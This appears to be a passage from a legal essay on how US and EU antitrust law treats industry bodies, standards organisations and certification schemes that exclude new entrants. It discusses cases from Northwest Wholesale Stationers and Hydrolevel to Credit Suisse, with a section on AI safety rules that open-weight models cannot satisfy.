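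Pacific called this a pretext for punishing its wholesale business, because the members had known all about the sale. The Court wrote in a footnote that if an expulsion is not substantially related to the purposes that justify a cooperative, a court may infer an intent to harm a competitor. But it would weigh that evidence under the rule of reason, not the per se rule. The Court was more favorable to entrants in another footnote, where it said that a body that still deals with a firm, but on worse terms, might commit a per se violation if the difference puts the firm at a severe competitive disadvantage. The rebates that Pacific lost, worth about 0.13% of its sales, were far too small to do that.

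### Why the missing hearing did not decide the case

Pacific had focused on the lack of a hearing, and the Ninth Circuit had ruled in its favour on that ground. The court reasoned that the expulsion was a group boycott, and illegal per se unless a statute allowed it. It found such a statute in the Robinson-Patman Act, a 1936 law against price discrimination that lets cooperatives pay rebates to their members. The court took this as permission for cooperatives to regulate themselves. It then read *Silver* to mean that a self-regulating body gets the more lenient rule of reason only if it provides a fair procedure.

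The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, with two justices not taking part. The rebate provision protects cooperatives from certain claims under the Robinson-Patman Act, and Congress had not meant it as a general licence to regulate an industry. Justice Brennan then stated the broader principle that whether an expulsion is illegal per se does not depend on the procedure used.

This is consistent with *Silver*, where the lack of a hearing mattered only because, without one, the Exchange could not use its statutory excuse for an otherwise illegal boycott. The cooperative needed an excuse only if Pacific could first show that the expulsion broke the law.

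A body without a statute behind it still has good reason to hold hearings. If the cooperative had written to Pacific in 1978 about the missing notice, and Pacific had replied that everyone already knew about the sale, the directors could have explained why formal notice still mattered. That explanation would have been useful evidence against the charge of pretext. Or the directors might have found that they had no good answer and kept Pacific as a member.

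### How courts weigh harm against benefit: the soccer league

A more recent entrant lost on the last question in 2018 and on the second in 2025. The United States Soccer Federation sorts men's professional leagues into three divisions. Under its 2008 standards, a Division I league needed at least ten teams in three time zones, and a Division II league needed eight teams in two time zones. The federation later raised the standards, and by 2018 a Division II league needed twelve teams. A higher division helps a league attract fans, sponsors and broadcasters. Major League Soccer (MLS) has been the only Division I men's league since it started in the 1990s.

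The North American Soccer League (NASL) played in Division II from 2011 to 2017, with waivers from some standards in all but one season. The federation rejected its application to play in Division I for 2016 and, in 2017, its application to stay in Division II for 2018. NASL sued in September 2017 and asked the court to keep it in Division II until the case was over.

NASL could not get a preliminary injunction. Courts normally grant one to preserve the existing situation, and NASL argued that it had been in Division II for years. The Second Circuit answered that the federation decided afresh each year, so the existing situation was that NASL had to apply annually. NASL therefore had to show a clear or substantial likelihood that it would win, which is a stricter standard than usual. It failed, although the trial judge had accepted that it would suffer irreparable harm. Judge Wesley added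 that the ordinary standard might apply if the federation revoked a league's status in mid-season. An industry body that grants permission for only one year at a time thus makes it harder for a firm to stay in business while it sues.

On the merits, NASL asked for a "quick look", a shortened form of the rule of reason for restraints whose harm is obvious. The court applied the full rule of reason, which has three steps.

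The entrant must first show harm to competition. It can do this directly, with evidence of higher prices or lower output, or indirectly, by proving market power and giving another reason to expect harm. NASL succeeded indirectly by showing that the federation could exclude leagues through its standards and had raised them over two decades.

The body must then show a benefit. The federation argued that larger leagues are less likely to collapse, that teams in several time zones attract more fans and broadcasters, and that financial requirements keep leagues stable. American soccer leagues had often collapsed, and the court accepted these reasons.

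At the third step, the entrant must show that a less restrictive rule would have produced the same benefits. NASL proposed the federation's earlier standards, including the eight-team minimum for Division II. Wesley replied that fewer requirements are generally less restrictive, but that NASL had not shown that the old ones would still work. NASL's history is inconclusive. The league had operated below the standards for six seasons, so they were not strictly necessary to run a league, but it had needed a waiver nearly every year, which made it the kind of league the standards were meant to screen out.

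NASL also pointed to conflicts of interest. The federation had originally delayed approving any rival Division I league in order to give MLS a "runway". MLS and the federation also sold some sponsorship and broadcasting rights together through a marketing company, which guaranteed the federation a yearly income. The trial judge called the early favouritism "troubling" and the marketing deal a conflict of interest. The Second Circuit found no meaningful financial conflict, partly because people with ties to professional leagues could not sit on the task forces that proposed the standards and had to abstain when the board voted on them. These rules seem an incomplete safeguard, because the directors who could vote still had a reason to protect the federation's business partner.

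### Why entrants lose on market definition

The Second Circuit had refused only a temporary order and said that NASL could still make its case. NASL added a claim that the standards were themselves an unlawful agreement. According to A&O Shearman's *Second Circuit Affirms Rejection of NASL Antitrust Claims* (2026), the trial court rejected that claim before trial and sent the others to a jury.

The jury took an hour and 45 minutes to find for the federation and MLS on February 3, 2025. It did not decide whether the standards had harmed competition, because it found that NASL had not proved a relevant market.

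A market here consists of the products and places that customers regard as reasonable substitutes, and its boundaries determine how powerful a body looks. Suppose a listing service carries 900 of the 1,000 homes for sale in a town. If buyers want to live only in that town, the service has 90% of the market. If they would just as happily buy one of the 2,000 homes for sale in neighbouring towns, which the service does not cover, its share is 30%.

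The parties did not dispute the market definition in 2018, but at trial NASL had to prove at least one of four markets. Two were for the federation's approval of Division I and Division II leagues, and two were for the teams that those leagues compete to sign. According to Debevoise's *U.S. Soccer Verdict Shows Importance of Defining Relevant Antitrust Markets* (2025), NASL argued that Division III was no substitute for the higher divisions and that the market covered only the United States and Canada. The defendants replied that a league could start in Division III, in another sport's market, or in another country. They pointed out that Orlando City had moved from Division III to Division I, and that a rival league, the USL, had moved from Division III to Division II.

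Jurors do not have to explain a verdict, so nobody knows which argument persuaded them. The examples show that a team or league can move up to a higher division, but not that Division III would have offered NASL comparable income in the meantime. NASL's markets were also rather abstract, because only a league "buys" a Division II designation, while fans buy tickets and broadcasters buy matches.

NASL asked for a new trial, arguing that it should not have needed to prove a market. The Second Circuit refused in May 2026. NASL had endorsed the jury instructions it now attacked, and its argument was also wrong, because rules for league sports can help competition and courts must judge them under the rule of reason. The court did not review the early dismissal of the claim against the standards themselves, because that claim would also have failed without proof of a market.

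Bloomberg Government's *Defining a ‘Market’ Creates Headaches for Antitrust Plaintiffs* (2025) called market definition a stumbling block in several recent high-stakes cases. A narrow market makes the body look powerful but lets the defendants point to substitutes, while a broad one may leave the body with too small a share to matter. Entrants have particular trouble defining the market because the best evidence is how customers responded to changes in prices or choices, and a firm that never got into the market has few customers to ask.

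### When a body stops its members from dealing with a rival

Entrants have done better against rules that restrict members' dealings with outsiders. The PLS database let real-estate agents list homes outside the Multiple Listing Services. The National Association of Realtors then required members of its affiliated services who listed a home on PLS to list it on a Multiple Listing Service as well, which gave them less reason to use PLS. A trial judge dismissed PLS's suit because it had not alleged harm to home buyers and sellers. The Ninth Circuit revived the suit in *The PLS.com, LLC v. NAR* (2022), holding that it was enough for PLS to allege that the policy made it almost impossible for new databases to become established and left agents with fewer choices and higher prices. The court decided only that the suit could go ahead, not whether the allegations were true.

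The swimming federation FINA, now called World Aquatics, had a harsher rule. It forbade national federations from dealing with unaffiliated bodies and required them to suspend, for one to two years, anyone who took part in an unapproved event. The International Swimming League wanted to hold its own meets in 2018. FINA never suspended a swimmer under this rule, but swimmers understood that they might miss the Olympics, and the league did not hold its 2018 events.

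The league and a group of swimmers sued but missed a deadline for their expert report. Without an expert they could not prove a market, the same failure that later defeated NASL, and they lost in the trial court. The Ninth Circuit reversed in *Shields v. World Aquatics* (2024). The ruling is not precedent, but it shows two ways to proceed without proving a market. Under the factors from *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*, a jury could find a per se boycott if it concluded that the rule cut the league off from top swimmers and had no purpose except to harm FINA's rivals. Or it could apply the rule of reason without a defined market, because there was direct evidence that the rule had reduced both the number of meets and swimmers' pay.

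FINA argued, as the soccer federation had, that sports need rules. The court answered that FINA could organize meets and keep its calendar without punishing swimmers who raced elsewhere. The main difference between the two cases is probably that the soccer standards determined which leagues qualified for a division, whereas FINA's rule applied to members who wanted to do business with someone else.

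In January 2026 a jury found that World Aquatics had taken part in an unlawful boycott and awarded the International Swimming League $1. Trebling raised this to $3, according to Wilts (2026) in *World Aquatics liable for boycott, but $1 verdict shows limits*. The league had asked for more than $40 million. Daily Journal's *Jury finds World Aquatics boycott illegal, awards International Swimming League $1* (2026) reported that the jury saw no proof of significant financial harm.

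World Aquatics' lawyers told Koenig (2026), in *How World Aquatics Lost An Antitrust Case, But Owed Only $1*, that they spent little time denying the boycott and told the jury it had lasted only from May to December 2018. The league then ran 38 events over three seasons and, by their account, failed through its own mistakes. The swimmers did better than the league, receiving a $4.63 million settlement and World Aquatics' agreement not to enforce the rule, which it had already changed in 2019.

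### How the European rule differs

On December 21, 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on two cases about sports bodies that run competitions and also decide whether anyone else may run one.

*European Superleague Company v FIFA and UEFA* arose from a plan by some of Europe's richest soccer clubs to start their own league. FIFA and UEFA, the sport's world and European governing bodies, required organizers to get their approval for a new club competition and could punish clubs and players who took part in an unapproved one. The Court held that an organization with this power over its own potential competitors has a conflict of interest. It may use the power only under criteria that are transparent, objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate, and its procedure and penalties must meet the same standard. FIFA and UEFA had no such criteria, so their rules were both an abuse of a dominant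 position and an unlawful restriction of competition.

*International Skating Union v Commission* began with a complaint by two Dutch speed skaters. The Union could ban skaters, in some cases for life, for racing in events it had not approved. The Court upheld the European Commission's finding that these rules restricted competition by their nature, so the Commission did not have to prove their actual effects. The Court also objected that skaters could challenge the Union's decisions only before a sports arbitration tribunal in Switzerland, whose rulings EU courts could not effectively review.

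Under *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*, an unfair procedure does not by itself break US antitrust law, and an entrant usually has to prove that the refusal harmed competition. In the EU, by contrast, a dominant body that authorizes its own competitors breaks the law if it has no proper criteria, even if it could have given a good reason for each refusal. The body can still try to justify its rules by proving that they bring benefits which consumers share.

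Under the European rule, a body with proper criteria may still reject an applicant that fails them, and the Court did not say that FIFA and UEFA had to approve the Super League. NASL might also have lost in Europe, because the American federation published its minimum numbers of teams and time zones and did not run a league itself, although it earned money alongside one. Its waivers would have been easier to challenge, because a league that depended on them could not tell from the published minimums whether it would be allowed to play the following year.

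## How to judge safety tests and certificates that shut out a rival

The soccer federation's standards were based on the number of teams and time zones, and any league could check its own numbers against them. A safety test is harder to dispute. An industry body can use one to keep a firm out of the market without refusing it membership, either by writing a technical standard that the firm's product fails or by interpreting an existing standard so that the product fails. The body can then say, perhaps sincerely, that it has nothing against the firm.

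About 600 private organizations set standards in the United States, according to *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (Hovenkamp, 2026). Few have authority over non-members, but legislatures copy their standards into building codes, and insurers sometimes refuse to cover products that don't meet them. So anyone judging a standard should find out early who acts on it.

### A seal that gas companies insisted on

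Radiant Burners made a ceramic gas burner for heating houses. The American Gas Association, which tested burners and put its seal on the ones that passed, refused to approve it, and two gas distributors then refused to supply gas for it. In *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1961), the company alleged that the tests were not objective, that the association's laboratories applied no fixed standard, and that some of its competitors influenced the tests. It also alleged that competing manufacturers and both distributors had been represented on a committee that made decisions for the association.

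The company had not proved any of this. The trial judge had dismissed the suit on the complaint alone, and the appeals court had agreed. The Supreme Court reversed in a short unsigned opinion. It held that an excluded firm need only allege damage to itself and facts that amount to a violation. The refusal to supply gas is the most important allegation, because without it a homeowner could have ignored the missing seal.

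Hovenkamp describes the Court of the 1960s as so suspicious of private safety standards that it applied something close to a per se rule. Courts now judge genuine standard-setting under the rule of reason. A company denied a seal today would have to show that the standard limited competition in price or quality and that the body had market power, which is usually easy to show if the body covers a whole industry. It is therefore risky to cite *Radiant Burners* as proof that denying a seal is illegal in itself. Hovenkamp thinks that members of a standards body may lawfully agree not to use a product that the body has found unsafe. The quality of the finding then matters a great deal, because the members will boycott a product that fails the test.

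### A competitor who interpreted the code

A heating boiler can explode if it keeps firing with too little water. The boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) therefore requires a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low. In 1971 a newcomer, Hydrolevel, won the Brooklyn gas company as a customer from McDonnell & Miller, which dominated the market for these devices. Some Hydrolevel models waited briefly before cutting the fuel, so that ordinary turbulence in the water would not keep switching the burner on and off.

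The code required the device to cut off the fuel when the water fell to the lowest visible part of the gauge glass, but the clause did not mention delays. Texas A&M University's *American Society Of Mechanical Engineering (ASME) Versus Hydrolevel Corp*, a teaching case for engineering students, describes how Eugene Mitchell, head of sales at McDonnell & Miller, sought an official interpretation that ruled delays out. His colleague John James belonged to ASME's subcommittee on heating boilers and had been one of the clause's main drafters. In April 1971 the two men had dinner in Chicago with the subcommittee's chairman, T.R. Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurance company. Hardin agreed with their interpretation.

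James then drafted a letter asking ASME what the clause meant, without naming Hydrolevel, and Hardin suggested changes. ASME's staff received thousands of such letters a year and passed the unusual ones to the chairman of the relevant subcommittee, who in this case was Hardin. He called his answer an "unofficial communication", which allowed him to send it without consulting the rest of the subcommittee.

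Hardin wrote that a cutoff must operate immediately. An ASME employee signed the answer, which went out on ASME's stationery, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to turn customers against Hydrolevel. Hydrolevel learned of the letter only in early 1972, from a former customer who had a copy, and asked ASME for a correction. The full subcommittee met and confirmed part of Hardin's interpretation. James, by then the subcommittee's chairman, stayed out of the discussion but helped draft a critical part of the reply. Hydrolevel never sold enough devices to survive and eventually went bankrupt.

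In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices voted to hold ASME liable for what its volunteers did, although ASME argued that it had gained nothing from it. Justice Blackmun, writing for five of the six, held that ASME was responsible because the volunteers had acted with its apparent authority. What they wrote influenced customers only because of ASME's reputation for expertise in boiler safety. Blackmun reasoned that ASME was best placed to stop people from abusing that reputation. If it were liable only for acts it had approved, it could protect itself by knowing as little as possible about what its committees did.

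ASME settled the case for $4.75 million after a second trial on damages. (Congress has since reduced the damages that some standards developers face.) ASME also began requiring at least five people, instead of two, to review each interpretation before it went out. It published its replies to nonstandard inquiries every month and printed a notice of the right to appeal on the letterhead it used for them. Staff and committee volunteers had to sign a pledge to follow its conflict-of-interest rules.

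Publishing the letter would probably have helped Hydrolevel more than adding four reviewers. The reviewers might have deferred to Hardin, who was the chairman and an expert, but with publication Hydrolevel would have seen the letter within weeks instead of most of a year later. ASME's liability did not depend on whether the time delay in Hydrolevel's device was dangerous. The subcommittee's partial agreement with Hardin suggests that his engineering may have been partly right, but this is weak evidence because of James's role in the reply.

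### A vote that competitors paid for

Electricians run the wires in a building through tubes called conduit, which for a long time were mostly steel. In 1978 Carlon, a maker of flexible plastic conduit owned by Indian Head, asked the National Fire Protection Association to list its product in the National Electrical Code, which the association revises every three years. The expert panel on conduit approved the product in December 1979. Members at the association's 1980 annual meeting then had to confirm the decision.

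The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*, filed in the appeals court, describes how the steel companies agreed before the meeting to sign up new members who would outvote supporters of plastic conduit. One of the companies, Allied Tube & Conduit, paid the membership dues and expenses of 155 people, including its own employees and sales agents. Plastic conduit lost by four votes.

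A jury awarded Carlon $3.8 million before trebling. It found that Allied had "subverted" the association's way of reaching consensus by packing the meeting, and that this had unreasonably restrained trade. Allied was liable even though the jury accepted that it had broken none of the association's rules and had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. A body's own rules may permit conduct that antitrust law forbids, and a real concern about safety does not entitle a company to buy votes.

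Allied nearly won with a different defence. Antitrust law does not punish companies for persuading the government to act, even if they hope to hurt a competitor. Many state and local governments copied the electrical code into law, so Allied argued that influencing the code was a way of lobbying them. The trial judge agreed, called the association "akin to a legislature" and set the verdict aside.

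The Justice Department and the FTC answered that the lobbying defence exists to keep antitrust law out of politics and to respect the constitutional right to petition the government, which does not cover petitioning a private association. They relied on a 1962 case about a Union Carbide subsidiary that the Canadian government had appointed to buy and allocate the metal vanadium during wartime. A competitor alleged that Union Carbide had used the subsidiary to shut it out of Canada, and the Supreme Court held that the defence did not apply. If a private company working for a government does not count as the government, an association that only writes rules for governments to copy has an even weaker claim to that status.

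The Second Circuit restored the verdict in an opinion by Judge Lumbard, and the Supreme Court affirmed it by seven votes to two in June 1988. According to LexPlug's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc*, the Court held that the defence fails when the harm to competition flows directly from the private action, even if governments widely adopt the association's standards. If a city council reads the code and bans plastic conduit, the ban is the council's decision, and the companies that lobbied for it have a strong claim to protection. But many contractors and inspectors rejected any product that did not meet the code. When they rejected plastic conduit for that reason, they were acting on the packed vote, and no government had to decide anything.

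Companies may still argue against a competitor's product. The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission noted that giving a standards body accurate technical information about the product's safety problems would generally be lawful. For example, Allied could have sent an engineer to present test results at the meeting rather than sending 155 people to vote.

Carlon had also sued the association but dropped those claims before trial, so the case doesn't settle whether a body is liable for leaving its vote open to packing. After *Hydrolevel*, though, a body would be unwise to assume it is safe. The association later reversed its decision under the threat of antitrust liability, and according to Hovenkamp, plastic conduit is now widely used. This suggests that the safety objection was weak, or at least that builders could manage the risk.

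### What a challenger must prove when the process looks sound

The National Sanitation Foundation, which set construction standards for commercial refrigerators, rejected a design from Eliason Corporation, a Michigan manufacturer of walk-in coolers and freezers. Eliason sued nine corporations and nine individuals in 1971 (*Eliason Corp. v. National Sanitation Foundation*, District Judge Joiner, 1977). In 1980 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, upheld the foundation's standards and its rejection of the design.

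The court saw the standards as beneficial because they gave manufacturers reasonable construction requirements to follow before selling a product and gave states criteria for their own safety rules. It held that a challenger must show either that the body discriminated against it relative to its competitors in denying approval, or that the body's conduct as a whole was "manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable". Hovenkamp treats *Eliason* as the leading decision on the conduct of standards bodies, and reports that courts have approved many product standards under its test.

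Suppose an industry body refuses to certify a manufacturer's cooler because food collects behind its door hinge. If the body passed a competitor's cooler with the same hinge, the manufacturer has good evidence of discrimination. If the body demands a hinge that only one of its members is allowed to make, and cannot explain why that hinge is cleaner, the requirement may be manifestly unreasonable. But if every cooler must pass the same cleaning test and this one fails, the manufacturer will probably lose, even if a good engineer would have set the pass mark lower.

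Courts have sensible reasons for this restraint. Judges and jurors usually know far less about refrigerator hygiene than the people who wrote the standard. Any useful safety test will fail some products, and each failure hurts the maker's business. If a body had to convince a jury that every failure was correct, with treble damages for a mistake, it might approve doubtful products or stop testing.

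Incumbents can shut out an entrant without cheating. Engineers can often defend several standards for the same hazard, and incumbents on the committee can choose the one that their own products already meet. The body then applies the same test to everyone, so the entrant cannot easily show discrimination. The choice is also not manifestly unreasonable, because respectable experts will defend it.

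This objection is strong, and *Hydrolevel* and *Allied Tube* do not answer it. Both plaintiffs won because of how their competitors influenced the decision, and neither court had to decide whether the product was safe. A juror can understand a dinner at the Drake Hotel or 155 paid memberships without engineering training. A committee that quietly picks the most convenient of four reasonable tests leaves much less evidence. Courts are probably right not to choose the test themselves, but that makes it more important for the body to control who chooses it and to record why it was chosen.

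### Signs of a captured standard

A standard is captured when the firms it should apply to impartially have shaped it to protect themselves. Nobody can observe capture directly, so a designer or judge has to look for signs, most of which also have innocent explanations.

One warning sign is a design rule where a performance rule would do. A design rule prescribes how to build a product, such as "conduit must be steel." A performance rule prescribes what the product must achieve, such as "conduit must protect the wires for an hour in a fire of a given temperature," which a plastic tube can try to meet. Hardin's interpretation of the boiler code worked like a design rule because it ruled out any delay in cutting off the fuel. A performance rule would have required the fuel to stop before the water reached a dangerous level, so a manufacturer could have used a short delay if its device detected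 the falling water early enough.

A design rule can have a legitimate purpose. An inspector can check in seconds whether a tube is steel, whereas a fire test requires a laboratory. Sometimes nobody knows how to measure the result that matters. A body that chooses a design rule for one of these reasons should be willing to accept another design from anyone who can prove it is equally safe. If it refuses even to look at the proof, ease of inspection was probably not its real reason.

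Another sign is that competitors wrote the test or decide what it means. Competitors often have the most expertise, so banning them from the committee could produce a worse standard. James knew more about the boiler clause than almost anyone. He could have explained it to the subcommittee in writing, so that Hydrolevel could answer him, and left the decision and the drafting to others. A requirement that appears shortly after a new product starts to win customers also deserves more scrutiny than one that predates the product.

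The voting rules matter as much as the committee. Anyone could vote on plastic conduit by joining the association and attending one meeting. A minimum period of membership before voting would have stopped the steel companies' recruits, and a limit on the votes from any one industry would have stopped the companies even if they had signed up recruits early enough to qualify. Another warning sign is that the meeting rejected plastic conduit after the expert panel had approved it. A general meeting that overturns its own experts should have to give a technical reason.

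An applicant that isn't told why its product failed can neither fix the product nor show that the tester made a mistake. A useful report gives the requirement, the measurement and the method, so that another laboratory can repeat the test. For example, it would say that cutoff took 14 seconds when the limit is 10, rather than that the product "failed to meet the committee's expectations". Some details may have to stay secret, because a company that knows the exact test can prepare for it without making its product safer. The body can still disclose what it was measuring and how far the product fell short, and let an independent expert see the rest.

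If a certification body doesn't offer retests, a small defect can exclude a product permanently. A manufacturer that fixes the one part that failed should be able to have that part retested soon and at a reasonable price. If it must instead submit a complete new application in the next annual round, incumbents gain a year without the competitor. The body may reasonably limit the number of attempts, since one pass after 20 failures is weak evidence that a product is safe, but it should apply the same limit to its members' products.

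### A rule that open-weight AI models cannot meet

A trained AI model is largely a long list of numbers called weights. Some developers keep the weights on computers they control and let customers use the model over the internet. Others release open-weight models, which means they publish the weights so that anyone can download the model, run it privately and alter it.

An industry body might require developers to screen every request to a model, block users who ask for help with serious crimes, and be able to withdraw the model within 24 hours. Only a developer that keeps its model's weights private can do all this. However careful it is, a developer that publishes them can't see what happens on other people's computers or recall the copies. A benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks for scoring models, can also exclude open-weight models. If a model must score 95% at refusing dangerous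 requests, and the score counts only safeguards that users cannot remove, an open-weight model may fail before anyone assesses what harm it could do. The bodies that AI developers proposed in 2026 would have to choose thresholds of this kind.

There is a serious safety case for such a rule. People who download a model can retrain it to stop refusing requests, or run it without its filters. If someone discovers a dangerous use a year later, the developer can fix the next version but cannot take back the old one. A developer that keeps its weights private can change the safeguards for every user the same day. If the model could give substantial help with a biological weapon, this difference might justify a large loss of competition.

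It is just as easy to argue that the rule is suspect. Free, downloadable models put pressure on the prices of companies that charge for access. If those companies control the body, they gain from a rule that only their way of doing business can satisfy. The rule also looks like a design rule, because it prescribes the methods of screening and withdrawal when its purpose is to limit how much harm people can do with the model. A developer might do that another way, such as by leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

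The two explanations predict different test results, so the body should compare models under the conditions a determined attacker would face. It could give the same team a month and $20,000 per model to get help with 100 dangerous tasks, and let the team retrain the open-weight model and try to trick the closed ones. If the team gets useful help with 60 tasks from the open-weight model and with 5 from the closed models the body has approved, the difference in risk is real. If the scores are 60 and 55, the rule keeps out a competitor for little gain in safety. If both scores are close to zero, the open-weight model probably isn't capable enough for the rule to matter.

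The body also needs to compare a new model with those already available. If models that anyone can already download help the team with 58 of the tasks, refusing a new model that scores 60 achieves very little. But an open-weight model and a closed model with similar scores at release may not stay equally safe, because only the closed one can get new safeguards after someone finds a new attack. The body could allow for this by requiring an open-weight model to score well below the danger level. It should then publish the margin and its reasons, since incumbents could otherwise set a margin so large that it excludes every open-weight model.

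The body's other rules can help show whether it believes its stated reason. If it worries about weights that nobody can recall, it should also require closed developers to protect theirs from theft, because a stolen copy is just as hard to recall. It should also apply the rule to any open-weight models its own members release. If it does neither, it probably doesn't fully believe its stated reason. Minutes showing that independent experts asked for the rule before any open-weight competitor was winning customers would suggest that the concern is sincere.

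Under *Eliason*, a developer of open-weight models would find the rule hard to challenge. The body would reply that it treated all developers alike and that the risk was at least plausible, and a court might well rule for it on those grounds. The developer's case would be stronger if the body had refused its request to run the comparison, or if the body's members had packed the vote. It would be stronger still if cloud companies that sell competing models belonged to the body and agreed not to run any model that failed. A small developer's customers often rent computers from those companies, so they could be left with nowhere to run a model they were free to download.

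## When government supervision shields an industry body from antitrust suits

A firm with good evidence of a packed vote or a discriminatory test can still lose if the court decides that the industry body is immune from antitrust law. Defendants usually raise immunity early, often before the excluded firm can demand internal documents or question officials. A firm should therefore find out whether the body is immune before spending much money on proving a boycott.

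Congress sometimes settles the matter in the statute. The Webb-Pomerene Act gives associations of exporters an express immunity, while the Telecommunications Act of 1996 expressly keeps antitrust law in force. The difficult cases arise under regulatory statutes that do neither. A court may then find implied immunity, inferring that Congress wanted the regulator's supervision to replace antitrust suits. In footnote 12 of *Silver*, the Supreme Court left open whether courts should infer immunity when an agency can review what a body has done to a particular firm. The Court took up that question in two decisions issued on June 26, 1975.

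### Fixed commissions: *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange*

The brokers who founded the New York Stock Exchange in 1792 agreed never to charge customers a commission below a quarter of one percent. The Exchange kept some form of minimum commission for 183 years. A former president of the Exchange told a House committee, which reported in 1913, that undercutting the minimum was one of the "most infamous crimes" a member could commit against the others. The Exchange suspended members for one to five years for a first offence and expelled them for a second.

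Richard Gordon sued the New York and American stock exchanges and two of their member firms in 1971 on behalf of small investors, asking for $1.5 billion. By then the exchanges fixed commissions only on trades below $500,000, but price fixing among competitors had been illegal per se since 1927. The U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless ruled unanimously for the exchanges in *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975).

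Justice Blackmun wrote that this was the "different case" mentioned in *Silver*. The Securities Exchange Act let the SEC order an exchange to change its rules on subjects including "the fixing of reasonable rates of commission", and the SEC had used this power. After the SEC began a study in 1958, the New York Stock Exchange agreed to reduce some commissions. In 1968 the SEC pressed the exchanges to give discounts on large orders, and it abolished fixed commissions from May 1, 1975. Congress confirmed the ban by statute that June but let the SEC bring fixed commissions back under certain conditions. A court that forbade them under the Sherman Act would take away a choice that Congress had left to the SEC.

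The Justice Department supported Gordon and wanted a fuller inquiry into whether the exchanges needed fixed commissions, while the SEC supported the exchanges. Blackmun replied that the Department had confused whether fixed commissions were a good idea with the question before the Court, which was whether an antitrust suit would interfere with the SEC's supervision. A practice can therefore be immune even if the regulator has concluded that it should end.

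Justice Douglas agreed with the result but would grant immunity only if the SEC was "actively and aggressively" using its powers, since otherwise nobody would be protecting competition. Justice Stewart, who had dissented in *Silver*, made a similar point in a separate opinion that Justice Brennan joined.

Unlike the price in *Gordon*, which applied to every customer, an admission decision concerns one applicant. Blackmun gave some weight to this kind of difference in discussing *Thill Securities* (1970), in which the Seventh Circuit had refused to dismiss a challenge to the Exchange's rule against rebates. He pointed out that the court in *Thill* had no evidence of how closely the SEC reviewed the rule, and that the Exchange could apply it in a discriminatory way. An excluded firm can make both points about an admission standard.

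He also distinguished *Ricci v. Chicago Mercantile Exchange* (1973), in which a trader claimed that an exchange had arbitrarily transferred a membership in breach of its own rules. The Supreme Court had paused that antitrust suit until the responsible agency decided whether the exchange had broken the rules. A firm in that position keeps its claim but may have to go through an agency proceeding before a court will hear it. Gordon also complained that the exchanges limited the number of members. The trial judge rejected this complaint because Gordon had never applied for membership, so a firm that wants to challenge an admission rule would be wise to apply first.

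### Resales of mutual-fund shares: *United States v. NASD*

A mutual fund pools investors' money and must buy back its shares on demand, at a price close to their portion of the fund's assets. In the 1970s, most funds sold new shares through brokerage firms, and buyers also paid a sales charge. If investors could easily trade the shares with one another, some buyers would avoid the charge. In *United States v. National Association of Securities Dealers* (1975), a U.S. Supreme Court case, the Justice Department alleged that the NASD, several funds, and the firms that distributed their shares had agreed to prevent this trading from growing.

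Some of the challenged agreements were contracts between funds and their distributors that fixed resale prices and stopped dealers from trading with one another. Such restrictions would normally be illegal per se. But the Investment Company Act of 1940 let a fund restrict transfers of its shares if it disclosed the restriction and complied with SEC rules. The SEC had accepted such contracts for more than 30 years. The Justice Department argued that this was too little supervision to justify immunity. Justice Powell answered that Congress had wanted the funds to act first and the SEC to step in if it disapproved, so the SEC's long acceptance counted as an informed judgment.

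No provision specifically authorized the other alleged offence, a conspiracy among the NASD's own members, but Powell found the members immune because the SEC had such broad power over the NASD. The SEC had to approve changes to the NASD's rules, could order changes itself, and had repeatedly considered competition when using these powers. Powell extended the immunity to the NASD's unofficial interpretations of its rules because the SEC supervised those too. If a federal agency had supervised the boiler code in the same way, Hydrolevel might have found it much harder to sue over the letter that ruined its business.

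Four justices dissented, including Douglas, who had insisted on active supervision in *Gordon*. *NASD* is the more worrying of the two decisions for an excluded firm, because the Court treated decades of agency inaction as a form of supervision. But that reasoning depended on a statute that let the funds take the initiative. If a statute requires an agency to decide every appeal from a rejected applicant, a backlog of undecided appeals should count against immunity.

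### Conduct that the regulator already forbids: *Credit Suisse v. Billing*

When a company first sells shares to the public, a group of investment banks usually buys the shares at a discount and resells them to investors. In 2002, 60 investors sued ten leading banks over the first share sales of several hundred technology companies. They alleged that the banks had agreed to sell shares only to investors who promised to buy more of the same shares later at rising prices (a practice called laddering), paid unusually high commissions, or bought less attractive shares as well.

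The investors seemed to have a good answer to *Gordon* and *NASD*. They argued that the SEC had already forbidden these practices, so an antitrust court could not order the banks to do anything that the SEC prohibited. In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), which FindLaw reprints in full, the Supreme Court still held the banks immune. Justice Breyer drew four considerations from the earlier cases:

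1. The regulator has legal authority to supervise the conduct.
2. The regulator actually uses that authority.
3. Applying both laws would create a risk of conflicting guidance, requirements or duties.
4. The conduct lies squarely within the field that the statute regulates.

Only the risk of conflict was in serious dispute. Breyer found such a risk because the line between forbidden and permitted conduct was so fine. While selling the new shares, the banks could ask how many shares a customer hoped to own in three to six months, but not whether, and at what price, it planned to buy more as soon as trading began. A jury might take the same conversation as evidence of either question. Juries around the country would probably reach different answers, and banks that feared treble damages might stop asking questions the SEC wanted them to ask.

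He also thought antitrust suits were less necessary here than elsewhere, because the SEC enforced its rules, injured investors could sue for damages under securities law, and Congress had told the SEC to consider competition when making rules. Congress had recently made securities suits harder to bring, and investors could have avoided those limits by calling the same complaint an antitrust claim.

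The Solicitor General had proposed a compromise in which the trial judge would first decide whether the forbidden conduct could be separated from the permitted conduct, and would dismiss the case only if it could not. Breyer rejected this because judges would still have to draw the same fine line between the two. Justice Stevens agreed that the banks should win, but for a different reason: he thought antitrust law allowed their joint selling. Justice Thomas dissented alone, and Justice Kennedy took no part.

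*Credit Suisse* makes implied immunity much easier to obtain, since a firm can now lose its antitrust claim even if the regulator agrees that the conduct was wrong. An excluded entrant may still be able to distinguish the case. The investors in *Credit Suisse* had another way to recover their losses, while an entrant might only be able to ask the agency to reverse the refusal. A refusal is also easier to identify than laddering, because it is clear when a body has turned down an applicant, even if the reason is disputed.

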